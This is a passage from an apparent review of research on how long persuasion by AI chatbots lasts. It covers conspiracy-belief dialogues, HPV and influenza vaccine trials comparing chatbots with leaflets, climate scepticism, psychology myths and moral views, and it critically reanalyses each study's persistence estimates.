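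Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 people (73 percent) returned, and return rates did not differ detectably between the groups. Rabb and colleagues showed each person the same summary of that person's theory and asked them to rate it again. In the persuaded group, average belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 on the first day and was now 70.3. By that measure, 80 percent of the drop remained. The persistence coefficient was 0.49, meaning that about half of a person's immediate change was still visible.

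The researchers explain the difference mainly by the control group, whose belief also fell over the month. The size of that fall can be roughly calculated. If about half of the 13.1-point effect remained, the persuaded group should have been 6.4 points below the control group. It was 12 points below its own starting level, so the control group must have fallen by between 5 and 6 points without anyone arguing against its beliefs. That is several times the drift within a single session in the 2024 paper. This matters for that paper's claim of no decay, because its main comparison left out the control group. The share of the effect that lasts may therefore be closer to half than to four fifths.

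The coefficient alone would be weak evidence, since noise in the ratings can produce a sizeable one. But Rabb and colleagues also compared the groups directly at recontact and found a statistically significant effect on the conspiracy belief. They chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is slightly weaker evidence than their planned tests, but participants had been randomly assigned to the groups. The same comparison found no significant effect on attitudes to Jews, where the sample was much smaller.

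### Theories about the shootings of Trump and Kirk

Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested the method on theories only days old. They did this first in July 2024, 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and again in the Kirk experiment. The first experiment had 789 participants, and the analysis covers 472 possible believers in a conspiracy theory. The experiment used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 and the same three groups as the Kirk experiment (a persuasive dialogue, a control conversation and a fact list).

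Both shootings happened after the models' training ended, so the researchers put a summary of the news coverage in the instructions. For the Kirk shooting, they also let the model search the web. Even so, its replies in 34 conversations included the claim that Kirk had not been murdered.

The immediate effect was 7.0 points for Trump and 7.5 for Kirk compared with the control conversation, and 5.6 and 6.5 compared with the fact list, so reading the list alone lowered belief by only about a point. That fits the finding in *Just the Facts* that a single message can work if it answers the reader's own reasons. Both effects are about half the size of those in 2024. The models had less evidence to draw on, but the samples also differed. The 2024 researchers excluded anyone who rated their theory below 50, whereas these two samples included many people near the middle of the scale, whose ratings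 had less room to drop.

The follow-up to the Trump experiment took place two months later, after a gunman hid on Trump's property in a second apparent attempt on his life. Of the 462 believers whose group was recorded, 270 returned. Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked them who would ever learn the truth about the new incident. Those who had had the persuasive dialogue had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would know, compared with everyone else (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84). Their odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people were also about half as high.

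In the abstract of an earlier version, Costello and colleagues said treated participants were "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the new event. This overstates the result, because halving the odds of a belief doesn't halve the share of people who hold it. If 60 percent of the control group thought the truth would stay hidden, halving the odds would reduce that to a little over 40 percent, a fall of less than a third. They also did not preregister the Trump study, meaning they did not publicly fix the analysis in advance, and they describe the evidence as suggestive in the current abstract.

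The researchers preregistered the Kirk follow-up, which took place about a month after the first session. Of the 1,042 believers, 872 returned. The follow-up had two outcomes, belief in a conspiracy behind the Michigan church shooting and belief in general conspiracy claims, such as that a hidden group controls world politics. The researchers planned two ways of analysing each.

| | Church shooting | General conspiracy claims |
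|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups, in points (95% interval) | −0.5 (−3.3 to 2.4) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| The same, adjusted for attrition | 0.0 (−2.9 to 2.8) | −2.3 (−5.6 to 0.9) |
| Persistence coefficient | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| The same, adjusted for attrition | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The group comparison found no significant reduction in belief for the church shooting and a barely significant one for general claims. The reduction for general claims was no longer significant once the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who had tended not to return. This adjustment was needed because, on one first-day question, returners in the persuaded group had been less conspiratorial than non-returners, while returners in the control groups had been more conspiratorial than non-returners. Comparing only the returners would therefore exaggerate the conversation's effect. All four persistence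 coefficients were significant.

The results conflict less than they appear to. If 12 percent of a 7.5-point effect carried over to the church shooting, the groups should have differed by 0.9 points, which is well within the interval for the group comparison. Judging by the width of that interval, a sample of this size could reliably detect a difference of about 4 points, and detecting one of 0.9 points would take about 20 times as many people. A null result would therefore be expected whether a small effect had carried over or none had.

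The coefficient also may not reflect the effect of the conversation. Noise in the first rating can produce a positive coefficient here too, even though the later ratings were of different theories. Someone who is generally suspicious but happened to give the Kirk theory a low first rating will probably rate it higher the second time, and will probably also be suspicious of the church shooting.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated that a reduction of 0.8 points for the church shooting and 1.2 points for general claims passed through the first-day change. This analysis relies on the same link between the ratings, so it is not independent confirmation. The group comparison is better evidence of cause and effect, and it leaves open whether any effect spread to new theories.

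The researchers would have learned more by asking people to rate the Kirk theory itself again. If half of the 7.5-point effect had lasted, in line with the persistence coefficient for the antisemitic theories, the groups would still have been nearly 4 points apart after a month. With a sample of 872, the study had a fair chance of detecting a difference of that size.

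## Vaccine trials that compare chatbots with leaflets and usual care

Most of the conspiracy experiments compared a persuasive dialogue only with an irrelevant chat, so they cannot show whether a page of text would have had some of the same effect. Vaccine researchers can test this with the leaflets that health agencies already publish. If they compare a chatbot with a leaflet and then recontact both groups, they can see whether a change of mind lasts longer after a conversation than after reading.

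A chatbot's effect on beliefs may last longer than a leaflet's. Costello and colleagues explained their two-month result with the theory that people keep attitudes they have thought through, and replying to a chatbot presumably takes more thought than reading a leaflet. Some vaccine trials also counted how many people got vaccinated.

### GPT-4o against a government leaflet

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbots with government leaflets about human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. The participants were 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada with a child old enough for the HPV vaccine. All said that the child had not had the vaccine or that they were unsure. On a scale from 0 to 100, parents rated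 their likelihood of vaccinating the child within 12 months at 27 on average.

About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group received no message. Another read a page of about 600 to 700 words from their country's health agency. The other two chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for hesitating. In one chat group, the model wrote in its usual style and produced about 820 words per conversation. In the other, it kept each message to three sentences and produced about 370 words per conversation. Parents who read or chatted had to spend at least three minutes doing so. All the parents then rated their intention again, and the researchers recontacted them after 15 and 45 days.

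| Effect compared with no message, in points (95% interval) | Immediate | 15 days | 45 days | Retention at 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) | 44% |
| Standard chatbot | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) | 31% |
| Short-message chatbot | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) | 35% |

Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the leaflet had a durable effect and the chatbots did not, which is a firmer contrast than their data support. In Penn Engineering's announcement of the results, *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), the senior researcher Sharath Chandra Guntuku also says that the effect of reading "actually lasted longer". At 45 days the leaflet's effect was statistically significant and the standard chatbot's narrowly missed significance, but that does not make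 the difference between them significant. In direct comparisons, the standard chatbot was 2.2 points behind the leaflet (interval −6.1 to about 1.8), and the short-message chatbot was 2.9 points behind (−6.8 to 0.9).

The chatbots' effect had not clearly disappeared either. The average effect across the two chatbot groups was 3.3 points at 45 days, with an interval of about 0.2 to 6.5, based on a rough calculation from the published intervals. This after-the-fact analysis gives a borderline result, but it suggests that roughly a third of the chatbots' immediate effect remained.

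The trial is evidence against the idea that conversation makes a change last longer. The leaflet and the standard chatbot had nearly equal effects on the first day, so if the chatbot's effect lasted clearly longer, the chatbot should have been ahead by day 45. It was behind, and the interval includes a chatbot lead of at most about 2 points.

In all three groups, the effect shrank by more than half in the first 15 days and then changed little. It may have levelled off, but the intervals are too wide to rule out further decay.

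Attrition makes the chatbot results less certain than the leaflet results. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents opened the second survey but left before finishing the chat and rating their intention, compared with 9 in the leaflet group and 11 in the group with no message. By day 45, the researchers had answers from 893 of the 1,297 parents. They estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each parent, which works if the parents who left resemble parents with the same known traits who stayed. If parents quit because the chatbot irritated them, the estimates make the chatbots look more effective than they were.

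### Why a leaflet can do as well

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, a larger American trial, also found no significant difference between chatting and reading on the first day. Its 7,368 participants, recruited in October 2025, had unvaccinated children or no children yet. A dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo raised the intention to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, compared with an unrelated chat. A brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention raised them by 8.0 and 5.5 points. The dialogue was more likely than the brochure to produce jumps of over 30 points, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The abstract mentions no recontact, so it is unclear whether those jumps lasted.

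In the Kirk experiment, by contrast, reading a list of facts changed beliefs far less than the dialogue did. The results may differ because parents' worries about the HPV vaccine are more alike than people's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. The parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial gave the most weight to side effects, to vaccination being a family decision and to their child not being sexually active. A single page can answer concerns that thousands of parents share, but a general list of facts about a shooting may leave out the detail that made a particular reader suspicious.

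The amount of time people spend also matters. Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot did beat a brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot. Their own trial set the same three-minute minimum for both, and parents still spent 69 seconds longer with the standard chatbot than with the leaflet. Outside an experiment, many people would not read a health agency's page for three minutes, so the leaflet's good result applies to people who actually read it. A chatbot might reach more people if they find it more engaging.

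### Five weeks of motivational interviewing

A longer programme might have a more lasting effect than a three-minute chat. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, tested such a programme on 177 adults in Hong Kong who had avoided COVID-19 vaccines or taken them only because a government, school or employer required it. Most had already had three doses. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps people work through mixed feelings and find their own motivation to change.

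For five weeks, one group worked through a weekly online module, took a quiz and talked to a chatbot called Auricle. The comparison group received weekly WhatsApp messages with links to government websites and also took quizzes. Li and colleagues write that a "logical algorithm" structured Auricle's conversations and language-processing software interpreted what people typed, so it does not appear to have been a large language model. One participant complained that the chatbot seemed stuck in a loop, and another that it could not respond outside its set topics.

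| Difference between the groups (95% interval) | After the programme | 3 months later | 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to be vaccinated (0–10) | 1.4 (0.0 to 2.7) | 0.8 (−0.4 to 1.9) | 0.2 (−0.9 to 1.4) |
| Vaccine hesitancy (10–50, higher means less hesitant) | 0.7 (−1.1 to 2.5) | 0.2 (−1.6 to 2.0) | 0.5 (−1.4 to 2.4) |
| Vaccine confidence (4–20) | 0.8 (−0.3 to 2.0) | 0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) | 0.8 (−0.4 to 2.0) |
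| Trust in government vaccine information (0–100) | 11.5 (0.0 to 23.0) | 2.4 (−6.8 to 11.6) | 4.3 (−6.4 to 15.0) |

Readiness and trust differed significantly between the groups straight after the programme, although both intervals begin just above zero. Hesitancy did not differ significantly at any point. In interviews, some participants said they knew more about the vaccines but saw little need for another dose now that the worst of the pandemic was over. The hesitancy questions also covered vaccines in general, so they may have missed a change in attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines.

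The chatbot's effect on readiness had almost disappeared after six months. Average readiness in the chatbot group rose from 2.7 to 4.5 during the programme and then fell to 3.6, while in the comparison group it rose from 2.4 to 3.1 and then to 3.4. About three quarters of the narrowing between the groups came from the chatbot group's decline, and the rest from the comparison group's rise. Both groups ended 0.95 points above their own starting levels, so by that measure no effect remained. Confidence did not show the same decline, but the groups never differed significantly on it.

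When someone missed a survey, Li and colleagues reused that person's previous answer. This assumes that people who drop out never change their minds again, so it should, if anything, have made the effects look more lasting than they were. They also report removing "the 30% top outliers", which is hard to interpret and could matter a lot when an interval nearly includes zero. They say that an analysis without the filled-in answers supported their findings. Even so, with 177 participants, the trial is weak evidence of a temporary gain and no evidence that five weeks of contact made the gain permanent.

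### Trials that counted vaccinations

The term "vaccine chatbot" covers very different systems. Of the six chatbots in the review *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication* (2023), only one could write its own replies, and in two cases the researchers had simulated a chatbot. The later trials that counted vaccinations used a similar mix of technologies.

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, tested a chatbot on 2,671 parents of girls in Shanghai and Anhui Province, where most families had to pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, a large language model, and drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked. Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, used a chatbot with prewritten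 replies for 610 adults from Pakistan, India and Nepal who lived in Hong Kong. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* describes a system that combined scripted, tailored content with AI answers to questions. Its 374 participants were Hong Kong residents aged 65 or older, who could get the vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection, for free.

| Trial | What the chatbot group received | Comparison | Vaccinations |
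|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Two weeks' access to a language model, with a reminder link every four days | Usual care | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% |
| Wong and colleagues | Scripted chatbot, messages and reminders twice a week for four weeks, booking instructions, access to human assistants | Usual care | Influenza: 57.8% against 1.3% after the programme, 68.0% against 2.0% three months later |
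| *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* | Tailored scripted content and AI answers, in four monthly sessions | Standard online programme without answers to questions | Significantly higher in the hybrid group |

Most of the 7.1 percent of parents counted in the Chinese trial's chatbot group had only booked a vaccination. Of these 92 parents, 75 had made an appointment and 17 had a vaccinated daughter. Under usual care, 24 had made an appointment and one had a vaccinated daughter. Official records confirmed the vaccinations, but the researchers relied on parents' word for the bookings. The trial measured the outcome after two weeks, while the wait for the version of the vaccine that most parents preferred could be half a year or longer, so it cannot show how many bookings led to vaccinations. The rate of completed vaccinations was 1.3 percent in the chatbot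 group and 0.1 percent under usual care.

The chatbot did not detectably increase parents' willingness to vaccinate. The share who were willing fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3 to 70.9 percent with the chatbot and from 72.1 to 68.1 percent without it. The change in confidence in the vaccine did not differ between the groups either. But 49.1 percent of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6 percent of the usual-care group. The chatbot group's scores on a ten-point HPV knowledge test also rose by 0.7 points more.

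About three quarters of the parents were willing from the start. They asked most often about safety, but many also asked about eligibility, cost and how to book. The chatbot may therefore have mainly helped willing parents to act. If so, a study that tracked only willingness would have found no immediate effect, and so no effect to follow over time, even though more parents had booked.

The reminders may explain part of the result. Only the chatbot group got a message about the HPV vaccine every four days, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the messages alone may have increased interest. Chatbot use was typically brief, with a median of one login and 2.9 minutes per session. A leaflet sent on the same schedule would have been a better comparison.

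The Hong Kong influenza result is much larger, but it should not be credited to persuasion by a chatbot. Wong and colleagues planned their trial to detect a rise in vaccination from 15 to 30 percent. Based on vaccination records, they found rates of 68 percent in the chatbot group and 2 percent in the comparison group. They randomly assigned only six community centres, three to each group. Anything one centre did differently, such as arranging a group visit to a clinic, could have affected about a hundred participants at once, enough to distort the comparison. Having so few centres also makes the estimate very imprecise. Three months after the programme, the influenza vaccination rate was 34 times as high in the chatbot group, with an interval from about 9 to 137 times.

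As well as answering questions, the programme sent reminders and explained how to book an appointment. The human assistants probably mattered less, since participants sent them only 18 questions. Wong and colleagues cite a trial of almost 250,000 people in Argentina in which a WhatsApp chatbot made it easier to get a COVID-19 vaccine without addressing people's doubts about it. Vaccinations more than tripled, so practical help can evidently have a large effect without changing people's minds.

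The same Hong Kong programme had no detectable effect on COVID-19 vaccination, although the intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine had risen significantly more in the chatbot group by the end of the programme. Three months later, seven people in the chatbot group and two in the usual-care group had been vaccinated. Wong and colleagues point out that Hong Kong had lifted its pandemic restrictions and that official guidance recommended another booster only for priority groups. Many participants may therefore have had little reason to act on their intention.

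The pneumococcal trial had a stronger comparison, because both groups used an online programme. Its result suggests that an interactive system can lead to more vaccinations than standard material. However, the hybrid chatbot both tailored its content and answered questions, unlike the standard programme, so the trial does not isolate the effect of conversation. The trial also involved four monthly sessions rather than one short chat.

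### Fading intentions and completed vaccinations

Sehgal and colleagues also asked parents whether their child had been vaccinated, and found no significant increase in any group by day 45. This is weak evidence against an effect, because only 82 parents across all four groups reported a vaccination. Compared with no message, the odds of vaccination were 1.72 times as high with the standard chatbot (interval 0.89 to 3.31) and 1.57 times as high with the leaflet (0.82 to 3.03), so the data are compatible with a small reduction or a large increase. Parents may also have needed more than 45 days to arrange an appointment.

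Brief influence can have a permanent result if it lasts until the person acts, because a vaccination, unlike an intention, is not undone if old doubts return. In the Hong Kong trial, 177 people in the chatbot group had received the influenza vaccine when the four-week programme ended, and 208 had received it three months later.

The delay before acting therefore matters. In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, the standard chatbot's effect on intention was about 12 points on the first day and 3 points after 15 days. A parent who could have a child vaccinated that afternoon would decide under a larger effect than one who had to decide again two weeks later. Booking an appointment can help, because a parent books while the intention is strong and then has to do something to cancel. The bookings in China could have worked this way, but the trial did not follow parents long enough to show whether they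 did.

People do not always act when given an easy opportunity. Sehgal and colleagues offered the American parents a link for booking a vaccination at a pharmacy. None of the leaflet readers clicked it, although the leaflet had raised stated intentions more than either chatbot. A 13-point shift on a scale may leave most people well short of acting, particularly when they started at 27.

How long the result lasts also depends on the vaccine. The HPV vaccine has a fixed number of doses, so parents have no further decision to make once their child completes the course. The influenza vaccine is seasonal, so a person who accepts it one autumn can refuse it the next.

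## Climate scepticism, science misconceptions and moral views

Cutting carbon emissions or backing a climate policy, unlike completing a course of vaccination, takes many decisions over years, so a change of mind about climate change has to last to make much difference. Two research groups have measured whether such changes last. One found that more than a third of the effect remained after a month, and the other that the effect had gone after two weeks. Experiments on psychology myths, intellectual humility and moral views help explain how results can differ this much, although none followed people for longer than two months.

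### Two climate experiments with different results

In an early experiment with GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, climate sceptics disliked the conversation but left it more supportive of the scientific consensus, according to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*. Business Insider India reports a 6 percent shift among the people who had been least supportive. Regression to the mean could account for part of that shift.

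Czarnek and colleagues, in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, asked participants to describe their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 did. The most common reservations were that climate change has natural causes (15 percent), that the problem feels overwhelming (10 percent) and that climate policies would harm the economy (8 percent). One group then had a persuasive dialogue about their own reservation, another had a control conversation, and a third had the control conversation and then read a standard message about the scientific consensus. The dialogue substantially reduced participants' conviction in their reservations, while the consensus message had no detectable effect on them. After one month, roughly 35 to 40 percent of the dialogue's effect remained.

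Hornsey and colleagues (2025), in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, ran two experiments, with 949 and 333 climate sceptics. In both, a short conversation with ChatGPT made sceptics slightly less confident in their views and slightly more willing to act. In the smaller experiment, general climate scepticism also fell slightly and support for climate policies rose. Doubling the conversation from three rounds to six did not increase the effects. The fall in scepticism did not last, and Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, describe it as having fully decayed after two weeks.

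The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Hornsey and colleagues started with a small effect, and small effects are hard to follow over time. If 333 people were just enough to detect the immediate effect reliably, detecting 36 percent of it would take nearly eight times as many. A non-significant result at two weeks could therefore mean that the effect had vanished or that about a third of it remained.

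The comparison groups also differed. According to Remshard and colleagues, Hornsey's team compared the dialogue with reading a press release about a climate science report. If the press release changed some minds too, the gap between the groups would have been smaller from the start than in a study whose comparison group chatted about an unrelated topic.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Czarnek and colleagues tracked the specific reservation the model had argued against, whereas the effect that faded in the other study was on climate scepticism in general. Someone can stop believing that the sun is causing global warming but still distrust climate scientists, and may soon find another reason for doubt because of that distrust. This is a plausible explanation for the fading, but neither team set out to test it.

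### Belief and willingness to act

Many of the reservations in Czarnek and colleagues' study concerned something other than whether climate change is real. Some people, for example, accepted that it exists but felt overwhelmed by it. An average fall in how strongly people held their reservations therefore combines people who came to accept more of the science with people who came to feel more hopeful.

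The dialogue's advantage over the consensus message was clearest for willingness to make sacrifices and for donations to a climate charity, which are useful evidence because they cost participants something. However, in their abstract, Czarnek and colleagues give a single range for persistence, 35 to 40 percent, without separating the outcomes, so it is unclear whether people's willingness to make sacrifices lasted as well as their doubts about their own reservations.

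In a trial, Remshard and colleagues recruited 1,201 Americans already concerned about climate change, since such people often misjudge which actions reduce emissions most. One group discussed climate actions with a model that had accurate figures on emissions and instructions to tailor its advice. The other groups talked to an ordinary model, searched the web or did nothing. Everyone then ranked 14 actions by their effect on emissions and said which they intended to take.

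Talking to the climate model improved the rankings more than doing nothing, but not detectably more than searching the web. However, people who had talked to the model were more willing to take high-impact actions than people who had searched the web, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference from the group that did nothing was similar in size but narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Support for climate policies did not differ between the groups.

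Remshard and colleagues also tested whether better knowledge explained the stronger intentions, and found no evidence that it did. They conclude that a model can motivate people in ways that do not depend only on teaching them facts. The effects were so small, however, that the test could easily have missed a modest contribution from knowledge. Still, a follow-up study that measures only beliefs or only intentions could miss a reversal in the other. Remshard and colleagues measured everything straight after the task, so their results do not show whether changes in beliefs or intentions would fade first.

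### An AI tutor against a textbook

Climate change is politically divisive in the United States, which might make opinions on it unusually likely to revert. Few people have a political stake in myths about psychology, such as the claim that humans use only 10 percent of their brains. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) asked 375 people to rate 16 common psychology myths from 0 to 100, then targeted the myth each person had rated highest.

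One group discussed that myth for three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received the person's stated reasons and argued against them. Another read a textbook-style passage of similar length on the same subject. A control group chatted with the model about healthcare, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Everyone rated the myths again straight afterwards, after 10 days and after two months. These are the average ratings of the targeted myth among people who completed every survey:

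| | Before | Just after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Control conversation | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

The AI tutor's immediate effect was 36.6 points compared with the control conversation, about twice the effect in Study 1 of the 2024 conspiracy paper and three times that in Study 2. The textbook's effect was 26.8 points. Neither the tutor nor the textbook reduced belief in the other 15 myths, whereas the conspiracy dialogues also lowered belief in theories that participants had not discussed. Corbett and Tangen suggest that psychology myths are isolated errors, while conspiracy theories support one another.

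The paper reports that the effects of the AI tutor and the textbook had converged by two months, but the estimates barely support this. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the tutor was ahead by 9.8 points on the first day, 12.2 after 10 days and 8.1 after two months. The two-month difference was not statistically significant (interval −1.1 to 17.3), but it would have been without the correction for comparing several groups. It was almost as large as the first-day difference, but the estimate was less precise. The tutor probably stayed ahead, by an uncertain amount.

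Both methods' advantage over the control group shrank. Based on the changes in the table, the tutor's effect relative to the control conversation fell from about 35 points to 20, so 58 percent of it remained. For the textbook, 47 percent remained.

About two thirds of the narrowing of the gap between the tutor and control groups came from the control group, whose belief kept falling although nobody had argued against it. Regression to the mean probably explains much of this fall, because Corbett and Tangen picked the highest of each person's 16 ratings, which probably overstates the person's usual view. The control group's belief fell by only 4 points during the first session, perhaps because people remembered the number they had just given, and by 14 points over two months. The tutor group kept 88 percent of its immediate change when measured only against its own starting point, but that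 figure exaggerates how much of the persuasion lasted.

### Fluent presentation or ordinary decay

Corbett and Tangen offer two explanations for the convergence they describe. The first is fluency. People are more likely to accept a statement as true if it is easy to process, and a chatbot can put a correction in familiar terms and clear up confusion at once. Belief in a myth might then drop quickly without much thought, and the myth could regain its influence once the clear explanation was no longer fresh. The second explanation is that the effect of any single exposure fades, whatever its format.

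If fluency gave the tutor its early advantage, the tutor's effect should lose a larger share than the textbook's. If all single exposures fade alike, both effects should shrink by the same share, as should the gap between them. In these data the tutor's effect kept a slightly larger share than the textbook's, which counts against the fluency account, although the groups are too small to settle the matter. Belief did rebound more in the tutor group between 10 days and two months (6.8 points against 2.7), but over the whole period after the first session the rebounds were nearly equal (4.8 and 4.3 points).

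Corbett and Tangen propose comparing a full dialogue with a script that gives the same information but requires no replies, and varying the chatbot's style but not its facts. Either test would need a delayed survey to distinguish the fluency account from ordinary decay. Under the fluency account, a smooth script should produce the same large drop as the dialogue and the same later rebound, while a harder-to-follow version with identical facts should have a smaller initial effect and lose less of it. Under ordinary decay, every version should lose about the same share of its effect. Corbett and Tangen also suggest repeating the lesson at intervals. This could make corrections last longer, but it would not show which account is right, because reminders should help under both.

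The textbook passages differed from the dialogue in content as well as format. They addressed each myth indirectly and did not respond to the reader's reasons, so the tutor may have done better because its arguments were more relevant. In the HPV vaccine trial, a leaflet written to answer parents' most common worries did about as well as GPT-4o.

### Intellectual humility after two weeks

Some researchers have tried to change how people think rather than what they believe about one subject. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, 400 Americans talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for at least 12 minutes. In the intervention group, the model explained intellectual humility, asked people to apply it to situations and then asked them to invent their own examples. The control group chatted about unrelated topics for a similar time.

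Participants rated their agreement with six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", from 1 to 7. The intervention group's average rose by 0.26 points and the control group's by 0.07. Scores rose by more than measurement error would normally produce for 14.5 percent of the intervention group and 4.5 percent of the control group. The measured effect was just as large two weeks later, though the data could not rule out that it had shrunk by nearly half.

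What lasted is less clear. The model had taught people that humble thinkers recognize the limits of their knowledge, listen to opposing views and revise their beliefs, and the questionnaire then asked whether they did these things. Participants who remembered the lesson would have known which answers sounded best, both on the first day and two weeks later. A lasting demand effect could therefore look like a lasting change in humility. The researchers argue that self-reports remain the main tool because no good behavioural test of general humility exists. A partial check would be to test whether these participants later revised a mistaken belief more readily than the control group when they encountered good evidence.

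### Models with a fixed moral outlook

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether talking to a model moves people's moral views towards the model's. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One used deontological reasoning, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they do more good than harm. The other used utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their overall consequences. Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the models and then judged whether the harmful act in each was appropriate.

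In half the dilemmas, the harm produced a greater good, so the two outlooks disagreed. In the other half it did not, and both outlooks rejected it. Comparing the answers gives a separate score for each inclination:

U = (share of harmful acts a person rejects when they do little good) − (share the person rejects when they do more good)

D = (share the person rejects when they do more good) / (1 − U)

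A person might reject nine of ten harmful acts that do little good and five of ten that do more good. Their utilitarian score U is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and their deontological score D is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. Separate scores are useful because someone can care strongly about both rules and consequences.

The follow-up study had 124 participants, 60 with the deontological model and 64 with the utilitarian one. They answered the dilemmas alone at the start, discussed them with the model a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Lyu and colleagues report standardized scores. In the deontological group, the score for deontological outlook rose by 0.83 and was still 0.60 above its starting level at the end, so 72 percent of the change remained. In the utilitarian group, the score for utilitarian outlook rose by 0.84 and ended 0.68 above its starting level, so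 81 percent remained.

The loss was statistically significant in the deontological group but not in the utilitarian group, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that durability depends on the type of moral inclination. This difference in significance does not show that the groups differ, just as a significant leaflet effect and a non-significant chatbot effect are not necessarily different. The deontological group lost 0.23 and the utilitarian group lost 0.16. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the difference of 0.07 is only about half its standard error. The utilitarian group could have lost more than 40 percent of its change without the study detecting it.

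The study also had no group that answered the dilemmas repeatedly without talking to a model. The randomized comparison is between the two models, and by that measure 57 percent of the effect on deontological inclination and 83 percent of the effect on utilitarian inclination remained. These two figures are further apart than the within-group ones, partly because people who had talked to the utilitarian model also drifted towards deontology after the conversation. With about 60 people per group, that drift could be due to chance.

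Lyu and colleagues interpret the persistence as evidence that people had internalized the arguments. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, and gave their immediate answers right after discussing each one, so some may just have remembered their decisions on particular cases. New dilemmas at the follow-up would help to show whether their general outlook had changed. A second experiment, with 274 people, did include a group without a model. The researchers found that the deontological model's influence was associated with less support for new policies on matters such as abortion and compulsory vaccination, but they measured this only in the same session.

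The short interval limits both studies. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, the tutor group's belief had not started to return to its old level after 10 days, but by two months it was about 7 points higher than at 10 days. The absence of decay in humility after two weeks is therefore weak evidence about the following month.

### Topic, firmness and interval

Neither the topic nor the interval alone can explain the differences between these studies. The two climate teams got different results on the same subject, and Czarnek and colleagues found more of their effect remaining than Hornsey and colleagues did, despite waiting about twice as long. Time clearly mattered within a single experiment, though. With the same people, myths and model, the AI tutor's effect relative to the control conversation fell from 84 percent of its original size at 10 days to 58 percent at two months.

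The effect of how firmly people held their earlier beliefs is harder to assess. On the first day, Czarnek and colleagues found that people's earlier beliefs did not change how well the dialogue worked, although Republicans' reservations fell less than other people's. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which conversations with ChatGPT made people less certain of most unsupported beliefs, but not of those about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. These results suggest that some politically charged views are harder to change, but they do not show whether such views return faster once changed.

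A high rating is also a poor measure of how firmly someone holds a belief. People in the myth experiment began at about 91 out of 100, yet the control group's rating fell by 14 points without any argument. Many participants may have confidently answered a question they had hardly considered before. Asking people to rate a belief twice, some days apart, before any conversation would show how settled it was.

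The available data cannot separate the three explanations, because the studies also differ in their models, comparison groups and measures. To separate them, researchers could recruit people who each hold several mistaken beliefs, some on politically charged subjects and some on neutral ones, and measure how firmly they hold each one. They could then choose at random which belief the model argues against and when to recontact each person. Everyone would talk to the same model, and the control group would follow the same schedule. If climate beliefs still reverted faster than psychology myths that people had held just as firmly, the topic itself would be the likely reason.

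## Political persuasion measured again after one to ten months

In the climate experiments, small samples made it hard to tell whether an effect had vanished or only become too small to detect. Research on politics has less of this problem because its samples are larger. In Britain, researchers have had tens of thousands of people discuss government policy with a language model and have surveyed thousands of them again, after one month in one project and up to ten months in another. Duration matters in politics because a campaign needs a change of mind to last until people vote, which may be the next day or most of a year away.

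### One month after talking to GPT-4o

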